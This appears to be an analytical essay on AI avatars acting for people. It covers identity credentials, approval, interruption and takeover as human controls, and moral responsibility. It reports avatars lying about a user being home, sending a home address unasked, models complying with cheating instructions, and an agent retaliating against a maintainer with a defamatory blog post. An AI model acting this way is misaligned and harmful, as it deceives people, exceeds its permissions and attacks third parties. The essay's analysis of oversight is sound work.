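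If the checks succeed, the venue knows that someone with control of Leila's account authorised this agent to make this kind of booking. A fraudster could not book the hall in her name without access to her account, and an avatar that tried on its own initiative to hire a ballroom for £9,000 would fail the last check.

The credential does not show that Leila understood what she was signing. Robb's "Allow Always" could have produced a valid delegation, and Usman's software would have accepted it. The credential also does not show that the avatar's statements are true. "Yep I'm here!" would still have been false with a signed delegation to discuss pickups attached, because Robb was not at home. Nor is a credential evidence that the recipient consented to contact, so an email to Pike would have been just as unwelcome with three valid signatures.

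Too much detail in a credential can also harm the operator. If Usman could read in the delegation that Robb would accept as little as $8 for the keyboard, he would have no reason to offer $10. A better design would let the counterpart check only what he needs to know, such as whether the agent may accept $10, and keep the limit private. A patient buyer could still work out the limit by asking about one price after another until the answer changed.

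If an avatar pesters a hundred venues, the agent's identifier lets them all report the same agent, block it, or ask the provider to investigate. Without an identifier, each venue sees only a single odd message. But the identifier is less useful if it is easy to replace, because an operator who can get a new one in a minute can escape a bad reputation just as quickly. The obvious remedy is to tie each identifier to a human.

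### The case against a name on every avatar

MPAI's architecture already makes a human responsible for every avatar. Requiring each avatar to name that human to everyone it meets would be a small addition, but it would be dangerous for some people.

Suppose a woman has left a violent husband and uses an avatar to ask about flats in another city. If her avatar must give her name, every letting agent she contacts will have a record that she is looking for a home there, and one careless agent could reveal this to her husband. Someone who wants to ask a clinic about an HIV test, or tell a journalist about a crime at work, has similar reasons to stay anonymous. Today, all of these people could phone without giving a name.

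The risk remains if the avatar shows a number instead of a name. If the number is always the same, companies can compare their records and learn that the same person asked about flats and divorce lawyers. An identity provider that checks each credential as it is used could assemble a fuller history, and it would also know the person's name.

One compromise is for the identity provider to confirm that it knows who the avatar acts for, and to give each person the avatar contacts a different number for it. The letting agents could then block or report the avatar but could not link its conversations with different agents. If the avatar defrauded one of them, a court could order the provider to reveal the woman's name. This protects her privacy from the letting agents, though she still has to trust the provider to resist hackers and improper demands.

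*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid that dependence. A person could use a credential to prove that they are a real human without revealing which one, and even the issuer could not trace its use. The credential could also limit each person to a certain number of avatars, which would make mass messaging harder. But if nobody can trace the person, nobody can hold them to account for a particular message, so no design can both guarantee that the person will never be found and give the person contacted someone to hold to account.

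The choice between these designs should depend partly on who started the contact. A letting agent who advertises a flat has invited enquiries and loses little if one is anonymous, at least until someone wants to sign a lease. A person who receives an unrequested message has a much stronger claim to be able to trace whoever is behind it. The woman looking for a flat could therefore stay anonymous while she asks questions, but a company whose avatar writes to 10,000 strangers would have to identify itself in the first message.

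## Approving, supervising and taking over

A letting agent who can trace an unwanted message to a company can complain, but only after the avatar has sent it. Preventing the harm requires someone at the company who can step in before the avatar acts or while it is working. That person can approve an action in advance, watch the avatar and interrupt it, or carry out a takeover, replacing the software in a conversation already under way. If all these fail, the person can still try to correct the result.

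### Matching the control to the action

The best form of control over an avatar, such as one that deals with a letting agency's tenants, depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is to decide.

| Form of control | Actions it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Could do serious or lasting harm, and can wait | Offering someone a flat |
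| Watching and interrupting | Take many small steps, each fairly harmless | Arranging forty viewings |
| Takeover | Depend on a live conversation that software handles badly | Talking to a tenant who is upset about a rent rise |
| Correction afterwards | Are easy to undo before anyone relies on them | Writing the description of a kitchen |

An offer of a flat needs approval because a family may give up its old home after receiving it, and waiting an hour for approval rarely matters. If the avatar makes a mistake about the kitchen, the correction can wait until morning, provided nobody travels to see the flat before then.

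Some dangerous situations leave no time for approval. If a tenant writes at 3 a.m. that she smells gas, the avatar should send her the emergency number at once. The agency still controls this decision if it wrote the rule for such cases beforehand.

Interrupting works only when an action lasts longer than the supervisor's reaction time. A supervisor can stop the avatar after the tenth of forty invitations, but a single email is sent too quickly to interrupt. Unless the software holds each email for a minute or two before sending it, the supervisor can only read it afterwards.

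### One operator, several conversations

Researchers in Japan have studied takeover in detail because they want one person to serve several people at once. *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations* (Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype for "attentive listening", in which the user does most of the talking and the avatar shows interest. Software runs each conversation, and a human operator steps in when one goes badly.

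The prototype switched to the operator if the user was silent for ten seconds, if the software classified more than half of its own replies in the past minute as unsuitable, or if it classified the user as having lost interest. The models for the last two triggers were right only 68.4% and 70.0% of the time, so the software would have missed some users who needed the operator and switched unnecessarily for others.

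The operator saw a running transcript of every conversation, with names of people and places highlighted. Ten seconds before a switch, a notice appeared on the screen with the reason. In a pilot with eighteen students, half used this system in groups of three, and half talked to the software alone. The first half gave higher scores for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction, but nine students in each half are too few to show much.

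In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) first let operators decide for themselves when to step in. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the conversations no better than those with software alone. The researchers suggest that the operators found the system unfamiliar, felt rude interrupting, or could not tell when to step in.

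They then added prompts with four triggers:

- the user is silent for more than four seconds;
- the user gives two very short answers in a row;
- the avatar gives three stock replies in a row, such as "I see";
- the avatar's last four replies contain no emotion and no follow-up question.

Sixty students each talked for eight minutes, twenty with a human operator throughout, twenty with the software alone and twenty with the mixed system. In the mixed system, the operator took over a median of 4.5 times and spoke for an average of 18.5 seconds in total, less than 4% of the session. Students rated the mixed system significantly higher than the software alone for empathy and interest, but not for naturalness, satisfaction or timing. The full-time human operator scored highest on every measure.

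That is a good result for 18.5 seconds of speech, though the takeovers may not fully explain it. Students in the mixed group knew that a person was listening, which could have made the avatar seem more interested in them. Four of the twenty never experienced a takeover.

The operator in this experiment could take over only when the software prompted them to. That restriction does little harm if the worst outcome is a dull chat about a holiday. It would be dangerous in an avatar that can promise someone a flat, because the operator could not stop an error that the software failed to detect. The software should therefore prompt operators but also let them step in unprompted.

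*Simultaneous Job Interview System Using Multiple Semi-autonomous Agents* (Kawai, Muraki and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which thirty students each had two mock job interviews, one with software alone and one with a human interviewer who handled three applicants at once. The interviewer saw transcripts, keywords and an automatic score for each answer, and decided when to step in and ask follow-up questions. The students' average rating for whether the interviewer had listened was 3.29 out of five with software alone and 4.14 with the human interviewer.

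The scores may also influence which applicants speak to a human. The researchers suggest that an interviewer could choose to talk to those with high scores, so an applicant whom the software underrates might talk only to the software.

### Robots at an aquarium

Kawahara and four co-authors describe later work in a chapter of *Cybernetic Avatar*, edited by Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana (2025). For about a month, six robots guided visitors around Nifrel, a combined aquarium and zoo in Osaka, while two operators watched for problems. About 90% of the interactions finished without problems. Most of the failures came from the situation rather than the language, such as a visitor speaking too quietly or the robot not detecting a face. An operator who sees only a transcript could easily miss such problems.

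The chapter also covers what an avatar should do when no operator is free. It can fill up to five seconds with sounds such as "uhm", and up to about ten seconds by recapping what the visitor has said. For longer waits, it has to introduce a new topic. These tactics suit a conversation about clownfish, but a tenant who has asked for a human would probably rather know how long the wait will be.

Kawahara and his co-authors want the switch between software and operator to go unnoticed, and they convert the operator's voice into the avatar's. The 2021 prototype instead showed users a picture indicating whether the software or the operator was speaking. The older design is fairer to someone who is about to rely on an answer and wants to know whether a person gave it.

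In a further trial at Nifrel, one operator watched four robots on some days and six on others. Yamashita, Mochizuki and colleagues (2026), in *複数人同時対話における引継ぎのための抽象型の対話形式の対話要約の実証*, report 654 takeovers by four operators over 28 days. They compared showing the operator a full transcript of the conversation so far, a prose summary, and a summary written as a short dialogue. With four robots, operators found the prose summary most useful. With six, they preferred the short dialogue, which let them see quickly who had said what. The best format may therefore depend on how many robots an operator is watching.

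Operators took over 315 times in fourteen days with four robots and 339 times in fourteen days with six, or about 5.6 and 4.0 takeovers per robot per day. Each robot may have had fewer visitors on the six-robot days, or the operators may have missed problems they would have caught with fewer robots to watch. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

### When two people need help at once

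Kawahara and colleagues make a simple estimate that one operator can serve five customers if software handles 80% of the dialogue. This is right on average, since five customers who each need a human 20% of the time need one full-time human between them. But several customers will sometimes need the operator at the same time.

Suppose there are n conversations, each of which needs a human with probability p at any moment, independently of the others. The chance that two or more need one at once is 1 minus the chance that none does and the chance that exactly one does:

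P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1).

With five customers and p = 0.2, at least one customer is waiting about 26% of the time, and the operator has nothing to do about a third of the time.

With better software, p might be 0.1:

| Conversations | Nobody needs the operator | One person does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 29.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 38.3% | 18.7% |

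Doubling the number of conversations more than triples the time when people compete for the operator. When one person needs help, the chance that at least one other person needs the operator at the same moment is 27% with four conversations and 52% with eight.

In practice, demands on the operator are unlikely to be independent. Several avatars may need help at once when a school party arrives, an exhibit closes without notice, or speech recognition fails for everyone. Avatars that run on the same language model will also tend to fail on the same unexpected question. While the operator is busy with one conversation, small problems in the others can grow.

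Suppose each conversation needs a human 5% of the time normally, but 55% of the time during bad spells, which make up a tenth of the day. The average is still 10%. With four conversations, the chance that two or more need the operator at once rises from 5.2% to 8.8%. With eight, that chance falls from 18.7% to about 15%, because the normal periods are quieter, but the chance that four or more need help at once rises from 0.5% to 7.4%. An agency that plans for the average will have enough staff on most evenings but far too few on the worst ones.

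One remedy is to give the operator less to do in each conversation. *I am both here and there* (2023) followed disabled workers who served in a café through several robots at once. All of them said this took a lot of concentration, and the researchers recommend giving operators only as much control over each robot as the job needs. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a system in which the operator speaks through one robot and can only ask a second one for support. The second robot chooses its own words, which saves the operator effort, but the operator cannot prevent it from saying something bad.

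### How approval becomes a formality

Approval avoids the problem of simultaneous demands if the avatar can wait, but people who answer many requests tend to stop reading them. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which asks for permission before it runs certain commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

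A careful reader would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after fifty or more others.

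An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The tired testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that replaces most approval requests with the automated check. A letting agent might do better than 13.6%, because a two-line email to a tenant is easier to read than a technical command. Even so, the decline over a session should concern anyone whose avatar asks for approval two hundred times a day.

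Many experienced users stop approving individual actions and rely on interrupting the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

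The Decoder, by contrast, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine turns in ten still pass without an interruption. Users also interrupt for reasons other than danger. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. A rise in interruptions is therefore only weak evidence that users are catching dangerous actions.

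Interruption also works better for programming than for correspondence, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back a message that someone has read.

### Fewer requests, better placed

There is good evidence that an avatar should ask less often, and only about things that matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions, so people evidently do read some requests. A plan is also easier to judge because it shows where the steps lead. Robb might have approved "answer messages" but rejected "agree a price, send the buyer your address and arrange for him to come tonight".

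Some of those rejections will have been about style or preference, not danger. Asking less often doesn't guarantee attention either, since even early in a session the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. A good request for approval should therefore be informative as well as rare, showing the recipient, the exact words and anything that can't be undone.

Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and developers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so an agent that asked only about these would ask once in 125 actions. But about half of that activity is software engineering. An avatar mostly writes to people, so a much larger share of its actions will be irreversible, and the agency would need to separate messages that need approval, such as an offer of a flat,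 from those that don't, such as a reply about parking.

Leaving that distinction to a language model is also risky. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases where the agent went further than its user wanted, the automated check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. Muse gave much the same explanation for sending Robb's address. A fixed rule to hold any message containing a home address avoids this mistake.

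An agent can also ask its user for input on its own initiative. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked users for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. MPAI's rule for escalating unresolved conflicts has a similar purpose.

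The case for fewer approval requests is convincing, as long as fixed rules guard against the worst outcomes and people read the remaining requests carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Correcting a representative afterwards

Some avatars act too often for their users to approve everything. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in political and other discussions on behalf of absent people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks for new discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It also ranks proposed joint statements, and the site combines all the rankings to select a winner.

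Users can edit or withdraw an opinion at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them the recent contribution that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own software, only 8 had ever revised one.

Although the other 83 may have been satisfied, there are signs that the agents did not represent them very precisely. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", which 36 people would be unlikely to choose independently.

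Correcting the agent's notes also changes only its future opinions. The old ones stay in place until the user finds and edits each of them. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the agent's activity, so the people who get the most from the site have the most to correct. The site also cannot distinguish a user's correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind.

Still, Habermolt is a favourable case for later correction because the site can recalculate a ranking, though it could not undo a decision that a council had already made using the old one. Nor can anyone undo the harm when a stranger learns an address, Usman loses an evening or a widower reads an advertisement. An avatar can apologise and a company can sometimes pay compensation, but neither reverses the act, so people need to control actions like these beforehand.

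### A test for supervision

A person controls an action only if they have the necessary information, time and competence, and a working way to stop it. A supervisor who lacks any one of these could not have prevented the resulting harm, though others may still blame them for it.

| The human needed | How to check | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Look at what the screen showed before the action | By Robb's account, Muse first mentioned the sale after it had sent his address |
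| Time | Compare the warning given with the time needed to read and decide | One operator with eight conversations, four of which need help at once |
| Competence | Insert harmless test cases and count how many the person catches | Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands |
| A way to stop it | Press stop during a drill and record what still goes out | Kawai's operator, who could step in only when the software allowed it |

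Suppose the letting agency employs Tom to watch eight of its avatar's conversations in the evenings. The avatar is about to offer flat 12 to a second family. Tom's screen reads "discussing flat 12", and he has ten seconds to object. He started on Monday and does not know that the first family has already accepted the flat. If he presses stop, the avatar will fall silent, but the offer email is already queued and will still go out. The agency could truthfully say that a human was supervising the avatar, but Tom had no control over the offer.

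The agency could fix this with a few fairly small changes. The screen could show the offer itself and the earlier acceptance. The system could send the email only after Tom answers. The stop button could empty the queue as well as silence the avatar, and Tom could practise on a few invented double bookings before his first shift. The agency should then repeat the test on its busiest evening, with all eight conversations open, because Tom may pass easily when he has only one to watch.

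## Who is morally responsible when the avatar acts on its own

If Tom presses stop and the letting agency's avatar still offers flat 12 to a second family, his manager may well ask why he let it happen. That would be unfair, because Tom could not have prevented the offer. But two families have lost time or a home, and it seems odd that nobody is at fault. Philosophers disagree about who is to blame when software made the decision. Some blame the person the avatar represents, while others argue that sometimes nobody deserves blame.

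### When an avatar's acts count as yours

Sweeney (2023) argues in *Avatars as Proxies* that the person an avatar represents is responsible. She starts from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of a proxy as something that both represents a thing and can take its place. The word "cup" represents a cup, but nobody can drink from it. Oat milk can take the place of cow's milk without representing it. Someone who votes at a meeting for an absent member does both.

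A robot that shows a distant user's face and moves only as the user steers it only stands for that user. An avatar that learns from someone's conversations and decisions, then acts in their name in their absence, also stands in for them. Sweeney argues that when a proxy does both, its acts count as those of the person it represents, so that person is responsible for what the avatar does, even where it had to decide without instructions.

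This responsibility has limits. In Sweeney's example, Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, and John picks a fight there. Bill is responsible for the vote but not for the fight. People rarely write such limits down, because custom usually makes them clear.

Custom is less helpful with avatars. Muse's acceptance of Usman's offer is like John's vote, because the errand was to sell the keyboard. The false "Yep I'm here!" could be part of the errand, because it helped arrange the pickup, or outside it, because no honest seller would ask for it. If it is outside, the comparison with Bill fails, because John is to blame for his own fight but Muse's case has no person in John's position to blame.

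The arrangement also depends on consent and on what other people recognise. The Malaysian model whose photographs appeared on MoltMatch had not consented, so the profile's behaviour was not hers. Recognition can change gradually. Few people blame a player for what a character does in a computer game, but Sweeney expects this to change as characters become more like their players and games more like the real world. Players could then become responsible for their characters without a clear moment when they accepted that responsibility.

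### What the avatar does not know

A proxy often has to act without knowing what the represented person would want, which Sweeney calls an epistemic gap. Suppose you tell your proxy which candidate to vote for, and the candidate turns out to be a fraud just before the vote. The proxy can abstain, choose someone else or follow your instruction anyway, and you are responsible for whichever it does.

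Human proxies fill such gaps with common sense. Someone deciding whether to give a dead relative's body to medical science might weigh her agreement to donate her organs against her wish for a traditional funeral, and could also ask her friends. Sweeney doubts that software can weigh such evidence as well as a human proxy can, so a person with an avatar risks becoming responsible for choices they would never have made.

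She considers and rejects two ways to reduce the risk. The first is to write instructions for every situation, which nobody can do. The second is to have the avatar do nothing whenever it is unsure, but such an avatar would be of little use, and doing nothing can also cause harm. An avatar can instead ask what to do, which works if there is time for an answer and the software detects that it needs one. Muse apparently did not detect this.

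Sweeney also points out that employers could exploit the arrangement by giving each employee an avatar in their own name, so that the company always has a particular person to blame when the software goes wrong.

Her argument is more convincing about accountability than about blame. She compares the represented person to an employer, who already answers for what employees do. But an employer can owe compensation for a driver's crash without having done anything wrong. The comparison therefore supports making the represented person explain the avatar's acts and put things right, but blame still depends on what that person knew and could have done.

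### Actions that nobody controlled

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that for some actions of learning machines, nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility. With an ordinary device, the user can learn from the operating manual what it will do, and accepts responsibility by using it. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode.

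No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lifts a wrong command, and the manufacturer's program was sound. But the lifts have since changed the program's settings, and making errors is part of how they learn.

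His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. Machines that learn in use follow rules that neither the manufacturer nor the operator fixed or can predict. Often nobody can supervise them either, because people are too slow or have less information than the machine.
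3. For some of these machines' actions, therefore, nobody had enough control.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. This leaves a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm but no human seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

An injured person can still get help despite such a gap. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm with a signal delay of twenty minutes. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with many accidents. The gap is more troubling for an insult or a broken promise, because the person wronged often wants someone to admit fault.

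The argument fits avatars less well than lifts. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose stored knowledge nobody can read directly, with older programs whose rules a person can inspect and correct. A current avatar usually has some of both. Nobody can read a language model's billions of numerical settings as rules, but an operator can read the avatar's instructions, permissions and notes. The operator may be unable to predict the next message but has more control than the manager of the office tower.

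### Blame for handing over the decision

One reply to Matthias is that the operator chose to delegate. Someone who cannot predict a particular act may still be able to predict the kind of harm. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground does not know which child it will bite, but he deserves blame for the bite.

Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. That defence is reasonable for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, which no person could run by hand. It rarely applies to an avatar, because the operator can usually read a message before the avatar sends it.

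How much blame the operator deserves depends on how likely and serious the harm looked and how easily they could have prevented it. Robb deserves little blame because he accepted a prompt from a large company whose product was supposed to ask before it acted. Someone who ignores a warning and lets an avatar write to 10,000 strangers deserves much more. An employee whose manager makes her use an avatar in her own name has not really chosen to delegate, so the manager should take the blame for that choice.

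A person who carelessly lets an avatar send a cruel message is to blame for carelessness rather than for the malice of someone who writes one, even if the message hurts just as much. Matthias is therefore right that nobody may deserve the blame an author would, but someone may still be at fault. If the operator took every reasonable precaution and the harm was a fluke, nobody deserves blame, as with the vehicle on Mars.

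### Several people at fault

Another answer is that responsibility is shared. Bonagiri and colleagues describe how this can go wrong with a cognitive digital twin, their term for software that models a particular person's mind and may act for them. Maya, a designer, has a twin that answers messages and attends meetings for her. It commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Colleagues may blame Maya because the twin acted as her, while the provider blames her data, which the twin learned from.

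Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish a twin's authority (what it may do for someone) from its autonomy (how far it acts without instructions). This helps divide the blame, because different people may have set each one. If Maya reasonably gave the twin access to her calendar, but the provider made it accept deadlines without consulting her, the provider deserves most of the blame.

However, the shares of blame may add up to far less than the harm. Suppose a designer at the provider writes a slightly ambiguous prompt, Maya reads it too quickly, and a client takes "Friday should work" as a firm promise. Maya's firm loses a large contract, but nobody was more than a little careless. In other cases, two people can each deserve full blame. If an engineer knowingly supplies a stop button that does not work, and an operator who knows this relies on it anyway, neither is excused by what the other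 did.

### Control without approving every step

Matthias treats control as knowing what a machine will do and being able to choose otherwise. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead set two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, is that its actions trace back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

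Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An avatar that answers a hundred buyers by itself may still be under meaningful control if it reliably withholds a home address until the owner agrees. Clicking "yes" to a hundred messages without understanding them does not give an owner meaningful control.

The keyboard sale seems to fail both conditions. Robb had good reason to decide who received his address, but Muse's behaviour did not respond to that reason. Robb also misunderstood what he had permitted. Someone at Meta may have known exactly what the permission covered, but the second condition also requires that they realised ordinary users would misread it.

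Designers can use this account to prevent a gap in responsibility. If both conditions hold, someone understood the system and knew they would have to answer for it. If the conditions are not met, the account explains why blame is hard to place but does not settle who deserves it. The obvious candidates are the people who chose to delegate to the avatar knowing that the conditions were not met.

### The person nearest to the failure

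In practice, people often blame the person who was closest to what happened but had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, who had failed to notice that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed.

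An approval step can put someone in the same position. Suppose an insurer's avatar writes to customers about their claims, and Dana must approve each message. She has 1,200 to approve in a 7.5-hour shift, or one every 22.5 seconds. Checking a message properly means opening the customer's policy, which takes two minutes, so even without a break she could check only 225 of them.

One message wrongly tells a man that his policy does not cover his operation. He cancels the operation, and the record lists the message as "approved by Dana". She did approve it, but she did not have enough time to supervise effectively. Nobody could have done the job as the insurer designed it, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota.

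This does not excuse everything Dana might do. If the message had begun with another customer's name, 22.5 seconds would have been enough time to notice. If she knows that her approvals mean nothing and tells nobody, she may deserve some blame for her silence, though less if she could lose her job for complaining. It helps to ask whether a careful person with her screen and quota would have caught this error.

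### How delegation changes behaviour and blame

Software can also draw blame away from people. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung's *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020) compared successful and unsuccessful conversations in a standard messaging app and in one that suggested AI-written replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned less responsibility to their human partner if AI had suggested replies. When it went well, they gave the AI little credit. The software of that period offered short replies, and a human chose whether to send them. Conversation partners might judge an agent differently if it writes whole messages by itself.

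People may also behave worse when they delegate a task than when they do it themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others told a machine how to report for them. When they had to give it explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they could only set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% chose full honesty.

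A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" can hardly avoid seeing that it is a lie, while one who chooses "profit" gets the same result without spelling out the lie. In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people give written instructions to other people or to language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully.

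These games weaken the excuse "I never told it to do that", since people can leave the method open to get something they would be ashamed to request. But the games were played for small sums, and the lies harmed no particular stranger. The results also do not show that everyone who gives a vague instruction secretly wants the bad result.

There is less evidence about avatars that speak in their user's own voice. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) cites research suggesting that people adopt AI suggestions as their own and later misremember which words they wrote. This matters for blame because an operator may sincerely say "I wrote that" or "that wasn't me" and be wrong.

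Zhang and colleagues have built ProxyMe, a prototype in which a user in virtual reality answers a question and then hears their avatar continue, sometimes in a clone of their voice. They plan to compare a cloned voice with a robotic one, and to have the avatar repeat the user's argument, improve it or reach the opposite conclusion. They have no results yet. The prototype takes about 11.6 seconds to respond, and this delay could by itself make the words feel less like the user's own.

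### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python graphing library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the request. The project accepts new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

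Shambaugh describes the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four articles on his blog, The Shamblog. The post called him prejudiced and insecure, guessed at his motives, presented invented details as facts, and used personal information the agent had found online. The agent's complaint was also weak, because the maintainers had set the task aside to help beginners learn and later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

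The operator came forward about a week later, still anonymous. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fourth article includes part of their statement. They say they set the agent up as "a kind of social experiment", to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably left out a "not", since they otherwise describe giving the agent almost no guidance.

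The activity records support this account, though they do not prove it. According to a later article on The Shamblog, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A human is unlikely to have typed all of that, but could have told the agent beforehand to retaliate. Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a human ordered the attack, because either possibility threatens the trust that public life depends on. But the answer matters a great deal for judging the operator, because ordering the attack would have been malicious, while the evidence so far makes carelessness the more likely fault.

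Under the proxy argument, the agent's acts would not count as the operator's. The agent's own page, *About MJ Rathbun*, introduces "a scientific programmer" and mentions no operator in its opening description. The agent did work that the operator wanted done, but it did not stand for anyone to the people it dealt with. In Sweeney's terms, it was a mere surrogate, like a friend who keeps your place in a queue. If the proxy argument were the only basis for responsibility, an operator could escape responsibility by giving the avatar an invented name. Responsibility must therefore also come from what the operator chose, could foresee and failed to watch.

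The operator told the agent to blog frequently and to record its dealings with other programmers. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a separate virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator had therefore recognised that the agent could do damage, but took precautions that protected only the operator. The agent reported comments on its work to the operator. Sweeney's proxies need to do roughly this when they are unsure, but the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

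The operator probably could not have predicted this particular post, but the general risk was foreseeable. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like it, and agents of this kind had become popular only weeks before. But language models were already well known for inventing facts, and an agent that writes publicly about real people, with no human reading its drafts, will sooner or later publish something false or unfair about one of them. Reading each post before publication would have removed most of that risk.

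The agent's personality file was another warning. OpenClaw, which ran the agent, keeps this file in plain text, and the default version includes the instruction "This file is yours to evolve". The operator later pointed to the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and could not say which model had added or changed some of the file's lines. Matthias worried about machines whose rules nobody can read, but the operator could have read this file at any time.

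**What the operator failed to watch.** The operator supervised the agent through its blog. According to the statement, they could read it to see what the agent was doing instead of receiving messages. They would therefore learn of a harmful post no sooner than everyone else. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and Shambaugh notes that the operator did not explain why.

Those six days are the least excusable part. Either the operator knew about the post and left the agent running, or they didn't read a blog they had set up to check on the agent. There was no responsibility gap by then, because the information was public and the operator could switch the agent off and had plenty of time to do it.

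*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic. It lists twenty conditions that make an AI system unaccountable and finds seventeen in this case. One is speed, because the agent went from submitting code to publishing the attack too quickly for any human to step in. But it could move that quickly only because the operator chose to let it publish without approval. The paper also notes that nobody could determine why the agent wrote the attack. This makes the agent harder to repair, but the operator is to blame whether or not anyone learns the reason, just as the owner of a loose dog is to blame when it bites someone.

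Other people may share the blame. Whoever wrote OpenClaw's default personality file encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. The companies whose language models the agent used could have trained them to refuse such a task. But the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did, and it is unclear which model wrote the post. Neither OpenClaw's developers nor the model companies told the agent to publish without review.

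Much of the blame people expressed went to Shambaugh. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its post directly. He was the only human those readers could see, and the post gave them a reason to be angry with him. He was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, however, because he had never been in charge of the agent.

A second incident that week shows what accountability normally looks like. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with AI-generated quotations falsely attributed to Shambaugh. Readers complained, the site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised under his own name. Shambaugh thinks the system worked here, because readers knew whom to criticise and the people responsible had a reputation to lose.

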